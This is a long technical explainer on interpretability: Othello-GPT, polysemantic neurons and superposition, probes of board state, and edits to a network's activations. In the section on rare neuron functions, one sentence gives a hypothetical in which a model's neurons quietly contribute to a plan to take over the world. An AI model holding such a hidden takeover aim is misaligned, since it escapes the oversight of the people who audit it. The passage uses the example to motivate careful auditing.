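It is hard to conclude that much from these scores, because the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. Between 26.8% and 37.8% of their top moves in random games were still illegal, so they hadn't yet learned the rules well. The last layer is also closest to the output, so models that predict similar moves would have similar vectors there anyway. The scores also depend heavily on the procedure. BART and Mistral scored 79.1% on random games when the procedure was given the correct pairs and 97.2% when it wasn't, although the extra information should have helped.

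### Same outputs, different organisation

Symmetries can't explain every difference between networks that give the same answers. An Othello network could test whether a disc flanks opposing discs with one mechanism that it reuses in all eight directions, or with eight unrelated mechanisms. Both methods could be right every time, but no reordering or rotation would turn one into the other.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends towards the messier kind of solution, which it calls a fractured entangled representation. The network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms (fractured), and things that should be independent affect each other (entangled). The paper compares this to spaghetti code, and compares its opposite, a unified factored representation, to clean, modular software.

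Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network produced each image by turning each pixel's coordinates into its colour. The researchers gave a network of the same shape new random weights and trained it by gradient descent until it drew the same skull. Since the only inputs are pixel coordinates, they could also display each neuron's activity as a picture.

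In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones, and some neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. The trained network had a patchwork of irregular patterns and became symmetric only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network opened and closed the mouth, while changing single weights in the trained network distorted the whole skull.

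Kumar and colleagues think the trained network is unlikely to be just as orderly along other axes, because its neurons contain fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and the bred network still varied more meaningfully than the trained one. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this distinction in terms of symmetry: two representations can have equivalent outputs and still respond differently to interventions.

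The skull example convincingly shows that such pairs exist, but it gives little evidence of how common they are, because each network draws only one picture and people chose the bred images over many generations. For large language models, the evidence is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which Kumar and colleagues say could mean either better internal organisation or better coverage of cases.

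In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) looked for practical consequences of storing the same rule differently, using the function y = |x| as a simple case. A hand-built network can have one weight that sets the slope on both sides of zero, but a network trained from scratch usually doesn't. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained both kinds on positive x only, to a new slope and back, and checked what happened for negative x. The hand-built networks forgot much less, and so did Picbreeder networks in a similar test with images. The advantage could disappear if the new slope was too far from the old one.

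Gradient descent itself may not be the cause. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained networks to do their task while also keeping their activations easy for a second network to compress. This produced more regular patterns in a network that drew a butterfly. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained this way reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about one-twelfth as many steps as one trained without the compression goal. Both follow-ups share two authors with the original paper, and neither tested a board game.

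## Does a single neuron stand for a single part of a rule?

When researchers examined neurons one at a time in image and language models, many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If every neuron in Othello-GPT instead had one clear meaning, we could recover the legality rule by listing those meanings. One neuron might respond only when a disc on C4 would trap D4, and another only when a disc on F5 would trap E5. The order of the neurons in an MLP wouldn't matter, because reordering them changes where each one is stored but not what it responds to. For several years the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped to propose that explanation argued that it was mostly wrong.

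### Neurons with several meanings

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in Google's 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, which is that cats and cars share no feature that would explain this, as far as anyone can tell, and the neuron just ended up responding to both. In a small language model, researchers found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

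If a neuron in Othello-GPT responded to both a trapped disc on D4 and an empty H8, we couldn't tell from a high activation which was present. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a significant barrier to the first attempt to trace computations through InceptionV1.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to more than one feature, from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition means that some neurons must be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic when the layer has enough neurons for every feature. When we rotated the vector for C3 and D3 by 30 degrees, each entry came to depend on both squares, although there were only two facts to store in two entries.

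### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show how superposition works. The input x is a list of n made-up features. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

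h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, b adds a constant to each readout, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared differences between x and x′, giving some features more weight than others.

With three features and two dimensions, we can place the directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), and set b to zero.

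| Active features | Readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, it makes the readouts of the other two negative, and ReLU sets those to zero, so all three readouts are exactly right. When two are active, they partly cancel each other, so both come out at half their true value. When all three are active, they cancel completely.

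This arrangement is therefore good only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. The expected squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features at right angles and always guessing the average for the third gives an error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. The crowded arrangement has about 1/65 of the alternative's error if each feature is active 1% of the time, but more than twice its error if each is active half the time.

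The trained networks followed the same pattern. With 20 features and five dimensions, a network whose features were never zero stored the most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them at overlapping angles, starting with the less important ones. It first stored them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then in other arrangements. A version without ReLU stored only the most important features, however sparse the features were.

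Larger spaces can hold far more features. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so thousands of features could share the space with little interference as long as few were active at once. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron, but they say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

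### Is Othello-GPT short of space?

Each of the 64 squares on an Othello board has three possible states, so a network could represent any position with 192 directions. Othello-GPT's residual stream has 512 dimensions, so all 192 directions could be at right angles to each other.

The network could represent an Othello position in fewer dimensions. Each square has exactly one content at a time, so its three directions can sit 120 degrees apart in two dimensions and the readout will always be right. The four central squares are never empty, so they need only one dimension each. The whole position therefore fits into 60 × 2 + 4 = 124 dimensions without errors.

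The position also isn't sparse, since exactly 64 of the 192 directions, or one in three, are active at every moment. Superposition works best for features that are nearly always absent, such as the name of a particular town in ordinary text.

The legality rule has more parts than the position. There is one pattern for each combination of a square where a player could place a disc, a direction from that square, and a number of discs the move could trap along that line. That gives 960 patterns for each player. They outnumber the 512 dimensions of the residual stream, but most are absent from any one position, so superposition could help the network store them. But the network doesn't have to store every pattern in the residual stream, because a neuron could detect a pattern and directly raise the score of the move it makes legal. The two players have 1,920 patterns in total, and each layer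 has 2,048 neurons, enough for one neuron per pattern.

This arithmetic shows that Othello-GPT doesn't need superposition to represent the position, but the network may still use it. The residual stream also has to carry the moves, their order and intermediate results, and training doesn't reward keeping features separate. Even without superposition, the arbitrary axes and missing labels would make the position unreadable in the raw numbers.

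### The V-shaped neuron

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for the networks that made it popular. Cammarata, who works at the American interpretability research company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as an example of mixed meanings. He now thinks the neuron responds to V shapes, which both a cat's face and the front of a car contain. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

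Cammarata's argument about another part of InceptionV1 matters more for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is spread across neurons this way and then recovered. If he is right, the original example lacked the recovery step that would have made it superposition.

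He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but by his account 99% to 100% are easy to interpret in the improved version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a large version has separate neurons for specific cars.

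The car neuron is less clearly evidence against superposition. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron. By that definition, a small network's car neuron covers many features. If combinations of neurons still distinguish between the cars, the network has stored the extra features in superposition; otherwise, it has learned a coarser concept.

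Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think its meanings were unrelated.

Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can activate strongly in a positive or negative direction, and he counts these two poles separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He also reexamined GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, compared with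 the 1.7% he had interpreted in 2023.

If most neurons do have different functions, there must be superposition in the residual stream. Othello-GPT has 16,384 neurons, and each adds its own direction to a residual stream with only 512 dimensions. Even if every neuron had one meaning, the stream could not keep the directions for thousands of different meanings at right angles to one another. The essay's evidence is about neurons, so it doesn't make the residual stream easier to read.

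### What counts as one job?

The 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each GPT-2 neuron. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of these explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations. This test is demanding because the explanation has to predict how strongly the neuron responds. Checking whether a neuron has one main function is a looser test, because responses that don't fit can be ignored.

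Qwen3-32B is also a much newer and larger model. The GPT-2 XL sample removes that difference, and its 500 neurons give a sampling error of only about 4 percentage points. But the measure still changed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better tools and how much from an easier test. Counting poles can also raise the figure, because a neuron that responded to cats at one end and tax law at the other would count as two poles that each respond to one thing.

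Cammarata acknowledges much of this. He says the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the time. He wants readers to treat the percentages as a rough guide, and says he included them because early reviewers felt lost without a number.

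Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and did much of the early work on Othello-GPT, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he found the work interesting but said that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. He did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability.

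The standard is loose partly by design. In a passage thezvi quotes, Cammarata proposes grouping a neuron's two or three meanings together, because the network probably treats them as similar. This proposal is hard to refute, since an imaginative person can find a link between almost any two things.

Some links are easy to check, though. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that mostly responded to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again, so these seemingly arbitrary cases fit the concept without stretching it.

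In Othello, whether a neuron stands for one part of a rule or several can depend on whether we look at its inputs or its outputs. For example, a neuron might respond when a disc on C4 would trap either D4 along the row or C5 along the column. These are two patterns on the board, so the neuron seems to stand for two parts of the rule. But either pattern is enough to make C4 legal, so if the neuron only raises the score of C4, it stands for one part. Each player's legality rule has 960 parts if we count patterns and 60 if we count moves.

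*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John", and someone who looked only at the inputs would see two unrelated topics.

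Even a neuron with one main function may do something else on rare occasions. Nanda worries that researchers could understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure that they had understood all of it. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that also contributes to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Similarly, an Othello neuron might almost always signal that C4 is legal, but in one game in ten thousand also prevent an illegal move on A8. The description "C4 is legal" would pass nearly any test on random games and still leave out part of how the network follows the rules.

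### Tests beyond the essay

The technical companion paper promised in Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results don't directly confirm the 90% figure. This model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its neurons for each piece of text.

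They first tested whether weak activations matter. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations on every run, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's practice of judging neurons mainly by their strong responses. But average error can rise only slightly even when predictions get much worse on rare inputs, which are the inputs Nanda worries about.

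Tigges and colleagues then looked at what makes each neuron fire and how later neurons use its output. They grouped these connections into roles and found that most neurons had either a single role or one overwhelmingly more important than the others. This is a better way to count a neuron's roles than checking whether its inputs look alike, because it depends on how the network uses the neuron. They also write that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic", a more modest position than the essay's title.

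Finally, the researchers had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. A second model that read only the description could distinguish a passage where the neuron fires from a random one with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a random passage rarely contains anything close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The descriptions evidently contain much of what matters, but this test covered only the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

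Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who are outside Goodfire, reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders, the separate networks that many researchers train to pull overlapping features apart. This weakens one reason for replacing neurons, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning. A small group of neurons can be responsible for a behaviour even if each also does other things.

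Shone and Dunlap, working at the AI company Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This counts concepts added at the same moment, so we can't compare it with Cammarata's share of poles that have one job. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the knowledge was spread out but still readable.

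In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What would decide the matter

Researchers could make the percentages comparable by fixing a definition of "one job" in advance and applying it to both old and new models. Human or automated raters should also see random mixtures of neurons, without knowing which items are mixtures and which are single neurons. If the mixtures often seemed to have one job too, a figure of 90% would mean little. Tigges and colleagues already use random directions as a baseline in their study of roles.

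Researchers also need to test a description of a neuron on near misses. If InceptionV1's neuron responds to V shapes, then a plain V should activate it, and a cat photographed from an angle that hides the V should activate it much less. If cats and cars activate it far more than other V shapes do, then "V shape" describes only part of what activates it.

To find superposition among neurons, researchers would have to look for a later neuron that, unlike any in the dog-and-car circuit, recovers a feature from a combination of neurons, none of which is dedicated to that feature. They could then change only that combination and check whether the later neuron loses the feature. A few solid examples would show that this kind of superposition occurs in real networks, while a careful search that found none would be good evidence for Cammarata's view.

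Othello-GPT is convenient for testing descriptions of when a neuron fires. If the description is "C4 is empty, D4 is white and E4 is black", a short program can search millions of games for every position where the neuron should fire. It can also generate near misses by changing one disc at a time. Researchers have described some of the network's neurons with logical conditions like this one. If they replaced every neuron in a layer with its description and the network still predicted the right moves, including in rare positions, the descriptions would cover everything in that layer that matters for the rules.

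## How can the position on the board be read from the activations?

If Othello-GPT represents the disc on D4, it does so in the 512 numbers of its residual stream. Researchers don't know in advance which of those numbers matter or how they combine, but they do know what is on D4 in every game. They can therefore search for the combination by training a probe, a small model that predicts a known property, here the contents of D4, from a network's activations.

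### Training a probe

Researchers run Othello-GPT on many partial games and save one layer's activations at the latest move. A program replays each game and labels every square with its true contents. The researchers then fit a classifier to predict the labels from the activations and test it on positions they left out of the fitting. Othello-GPT's weights stay fixed.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe. For one square, it is

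p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the activation vector, and W is a matrix with one row for each of the three possible states of the square. Multiplying W by x gives a score for each state, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose x had only two numbers, (1.2, −0.5), and the rows of W for D4 were (2, 1) for black, (−1, −2) for white and (0, −1) for empty. The score for black would be 2 × 1.2 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.9. The scores for white and empty would be −0.2 and 0.5. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 73%, 9% and 18%, so the probe predicts black. If the disc really is black, training adjusts the six numbers in W to raise the 73%.

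A linear probe for the whole board has one row of 512 numbers for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares, which makes 192 rows and 98,304 numbers. Each row is a direction in the activations, and its score measures how far the activation vector x points along that direction. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games to fit their probes on, but the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 samples. They fitted a separate probe for each layer and tested it on 1,000 other games.

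### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues first used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones, which have a layer of neurons between the activations and the answer. They tested both kinds on an untrained Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and one trained on random games. The table gives the share of squares that the probes got wrong, from the best layer to the worst.

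| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Random games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

The linear probes did only a little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did far better, with an error of 1.7% after the seventh layer of the network trained on random games. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in a form nonlinear "in an essential way".

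The error on an untrained network is only about 27% because about 47% of squares are empty in this kind of data, and even a network with random weights preserves some trace of which moves it received. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half of the 53% of squares that are occupied, an error of about 26.5%. The linear probes on the trained network evidently read occupancy well and colour hardly at all.

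### Mine, yours or empty

Nanda and colleagues kept the linear probe but changed the labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 90.9% in the earliest layer they tested and 99.6% in the best. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found almost the same accuracies, at most 75.8% with the old labels and up to 99.5% with the new ones.

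Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so the difference needs explaining. Suppose there is a disc on D4 and two of the network's activations describe the position. The first is 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. The second is 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is.

| Owner | To move | Activations | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | (1, 1) | Black |
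| Mine | White | (1, −1) | White |
| Yours | Black | (−1, 1) | White |
| Yours | White | (−1, −1) | Black |

The first number alone gives the owner. The colour depends on whether the two numbers match, which a weighted sum cannot detect. A linear probe would have to give both black cases a positive score and both white cases a negative one. But the activations in the two black cases add up to zero, and so do those in the two white cases. The black scores therefore have the same total as the white scores, whatever weights the probe uses.

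A nonlinear probe can solve the problem with two neurons. One computes the sum of the two numbers, the other computes the negative of that sum, and each replaces a negative result with zero. Their outputs add up to 2 for the black cases and 0 for the white ones. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could have worked this way, combining the owner of each disc with the player to move. If so, the network represented the board more simply than their results suggested, and the probe computed the disc colors from that representation.

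In the game "C4, C3", D4 is black after Black plays C4. White is to move, so D4 is labelled "yours". White's C3 turns D4 white, but now Black is to move, so D4 is still "yours". The disc on C4 stays black, and its label changes from "yours" to "mine". A disc's label therefore changes every turn unless the disc flips.

Tracking discs as "mine" and "yours" suits the legality rule because both players need to trap the opponent's discs between their own. The network can apply one rule on every turn, whereas with black and white it would need a separate version for each player. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching players each turn. Excluding the unclassified heads in the first two layers, nearly all the attention in the first four layers of Hazineh and colleagues' network followed this pattern.

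The original linear probes failed because they targeted a property that the network didn't represent directly. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". For example, a neuron whose value was the square of the distance between two objects would represent distance nonlinearly. But Newton's law of gravitation uses the square of the distance, so a network computing gravity might naturally store that quantity. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the activations are unreadable, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong property to look for.

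A probe that is 99% accurate per square gets an average of about 0.6 squares wrong per position on a 64-square board. Even at 99.6% accuracy, it would get the entire board right only about 77% of the time if errors were independent.

### Changing the board inside the network

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses this information to predict moves. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

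After Black plays C4, White's legal moves are C3, C5 and E3. If D4 were white, they would be B4, C5, D6, E3 and F4. An edit that changes the network's representation of D4 from black to white should therefore make B4, D6 and F4 more likely and C3 less likely. The researchers counted errors by taking as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board and comparing the two sets. If the top five predictions were B4, C3, C5, E3 and F4, that would be two errors, because C3 is illegal and D6 is missing.

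Li and colleagues used their nonlinear probe to find the edit. They defined a loss L that measures how far the probe's reading p(x) is from the desired board B′, then repeatedly changed the activations in the direction that reduced it:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

The number α sets the size of each step. The calculation is the same kind used to train a network, but it adjusts the activations instead of the weights. The edit changed one disc, and only in the activations at the latest move. Editing one layer was not enough, because the next layer could bring back information about the old board from earlier moves. In one case the researchers followed, the disc returned to its original colour in the next layer and stayed changed only after they repeated the edit in later layers.

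They tested 1,000 edits that produced positions reachable in a legal game and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. The example above is unreachable, since Black's C4 must turn D4 black. Without an edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors relative to the new boards in the first group and 2.59 in the second. The edits reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. The result for unreachable boards is particularly strong evidence, because those positions could not have occurred in training.

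Li and colleagues also used these edits to find which squares matter for a particular move. They changed the squares one at a time and recorded how much the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned something about which moves experts prefer.

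With the right labels, editing becomes much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a probe direction to the activations in each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Nanda and colleagues used the "mine" direction for a square as d to turn the opponent's disc there into "mine". In the two-number example, adding (2, 0) changes (−1, 1) into (1, 1), so the disc changes owner while the player to move stays the same. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, close to the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' gradient method on the same test. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

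Another direction in the activations corresponds to discs that the latest move flipped. A linear probe for this property reached an F1 score of 97% in its best layer. When the direction for one flipped disc was subtracted, the network's predictions mostly changed to fit a board where that disc had not flipped. The average error fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a weaker result than for edits to the board state itself.

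Probe directions can carry over between games with different rules. Chawla and colleagues trained each network on moves from more than one version of Othello. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could be used to edit the network's board representation in another version nearly as well as that version's own probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. The networks therefore seem to reuse much of their board representation when the rules change.

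Researchers did similar work on chess before and after these experiments. Li and colleagues credit a 2021 study in which Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves. Toshniwal's team inferred from the model's predictions that it tracked the board, but did not look at how. In 2024, Karvonen edited a chess network's internal representation of the board. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, report that his edits were similar to those of Nanda and colleagues, and that the network then produced moves that were legal on the edited board.

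### Separating squares from colours

A linear probe treats "D4 is mine", "D4 is empty" and "E4 is mine" as three unrelated directions, although the first two concern the same square and the first and third concern the same content. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether all 192 directions could be built from a smaller set of vectors, one for each square and one for each of the three possible contents, which they call "colours" (including "empty").

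The method uses tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for networks to store structured information. We record that square s has colour c by multiplying every entry of the square's vector r by every entry of the colour's vector f, which gives the matrix r fᵀ. Adding the matrices for all 64 squares gives one binding matrix B that represents the entire board.

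For example, let C3 have the vector (1, 0) and D3 have (0, 1). Let "mine" be (1, 1), "yours" be (1, −1) and "empty" be (−1, 0). If C3 is mine and D3 is empty, the first row of B is (1, 1) and the second is (−1, 0). To read the board, we compute a score for each combination of square and colour:

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

For C3, the scores are 2 for mine, 0 for yours and −1 for empty. For D3, they are −1 for mine, −1 for yours and 1 for empty. C3 is mine and D3 is empty, so the highest score is correct for both squares.

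Lee and colleagues didn't choose these vectors by hand. Their probe learns the square vectors, the colour vectors and a linear map M that turns the network's activations into B. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour, it read about 99% of squares correctly in the seventh layer. It has

64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582

adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. The binding matrix has only 52 × 2 = 104 entries, so it is too small to give every square its own separate space. The squares must partly overlap.

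A large matrix can sometimes be compressed without having any meaningful structure, so Lee and colleagues compared their probe with a standard compression of the 192 directions. At about the same size as the probe, the compressed version was right on only 85% of squares, and it needed about one and a half times as many numbers as the probe to reach 99%. The division into squares and colours therefore matches specific structure in the directions.

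The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which the network never received. About 60% of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to squares that were also neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations that encoded the same positions with random vectors, distance explained 24%. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the positions, because neighbouring squares tend to have related contents, but a good part comes from Othello-GPT.

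To change a square's colour, Lee and colleagues altered the binding matrix by

ΔB = rₛ(f_new − f_old)ᵀ

and converted the change back into activations. In the small example, changing C3 from mine to yours turns the first row of B from (1, 1) into (1, −1) and leaves D3 alone. On 1,000 test positions, these edits brought the average number of errors close to zero, even with several squares changed at once. Ordinary linear edits did equally well. But the researchers tried a range of edit strengths on each test position, which makes the results look better than they would with one fixed strength.

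The smaller probe describes the board more neatly than 192 separate directions do. This doesn't show that the network itself multiplies square vectors by colour vectors, and Lee and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it does. In the version with 64 numbers per square, the method just rewrites the ordinary linear probe. The researcher also has to know beforehand that the board consists of squares and colours.

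### Could the probe be doing the work?

A large enough probe could work out the board position itself by replaying the game from any trace of the moves in the activations. Its success would then show only that the probe had learned the rules of Othello. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied language models, where a typical probe predicts a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. A control task uses the same words but gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). "Walk", for example, might be labelled "noun" throughout the text. The language model can't have learned these random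 labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself.

The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while another scores 96% and 71%. The first is slightly more accurate, but the second gives better evidence about the language model because its selectivity is 25 points rather than 5. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that we can't tell whether the probe relied on relevant structure. It does not prove that the information is missing. Hewitt and Liang found that, for identifying parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear probes of similar accuracy.

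Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but dispute the use of control tasks. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), they point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task. The best way to solve a control task is therefore pure memorisation. This limits the use of control tasks for Othello, where the main worry is that a probe might compute the effects of the moves rather than memorise labels.

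An untrained network is a more direct check. If the nonlinear probe could work out the board from any trace of the moves, it should have succeeded on the activations of the network with random weights. It got about 25% of squares wrong there, compared with 1.7% in the best layer of the trained network. The training of Othello-GPT must have done most of the work. (Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network. Always answering "empty" would do better than that, so Li and colleagues' baseline is the safer one to use.)

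A random network might scramble the moves in a way that makes them unusually hard to use, though. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore measures how well one can predict the board from simple facts about the input, without a network. Garg calls this score the floor, and the best possible score from the whole input the ceiling. A probe's result then becomes

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

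In Garg's test of Othello-GPT, the probe for black and white scored 0.745, close to the floor of 0.768, so the placement of the discs was enough to explain the result. For mine and yours, the probe scored 0.986 and the floor was only 0.808. The full list of moves determines the board, so the ceiling is 1, and the probe covered about 93% of the distance from the floor to the ceiling. The evidence for a linear board therefore holds up against a demanding baseline, but 99% accuracy is less impressive compared with this floor than with zero.

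### Boards that can be read but not edited

Information can also be present in a network's activations without affecting its output. Hazineh and colleagues found an example in a one-layer Othello network. A linear probe recovered the board from its activations about as well as a probe on the first layer of the eight-layer network, where the probe got about 91% of squares right. The smallest one-layer version still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. But when the researchers edited the board represented in a one-layer network's activations, its predictions didn't change to match. The predictions of a four-layer network with one attention head per layer did change, much as they did in the eight-layer network.

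For this test, Hazineh and colleagues took a point in a game with two possible next moves. They ran the network on the second move, then changed the activations in one layer to represent the board after the first. If the network used that board, its predictions should have become similar to those it made after the first move. In the eight-layer network, changing the activations worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes were almost at their most accurate there. The researchers suggest that the network finishes working out the board in the middle layers and uses it there to predict moves, so changing the board in the last layers would come too late to affect the predictions.

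Brodjian and colleagues asked how the rules of the game affect editing. They trained networks of the same size on ordinary Othello and three simpler variants. In the first variant, a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour. Trapped discs still flip, but the easier placement rule makes flips rarer, at 0.27 per move instead of 2.2. The second variant keeps the ordinary placement rule but has no flips. The third uses the easier placement rule and also has no flips.

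Their probes could read the board well in every network, but each simplification made the board harder to edit. The variant with ordinary placement and no flips shows why a board can be easy to read but hard to edit. Every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so the colour of a disc depends only on its square. A probe can identify the owner of every disc from which squares are occupied and whose turn it is. The network therefore doesn't have to track colours separately, and if it doesn't, it has no separate record of colour for an edit to change.

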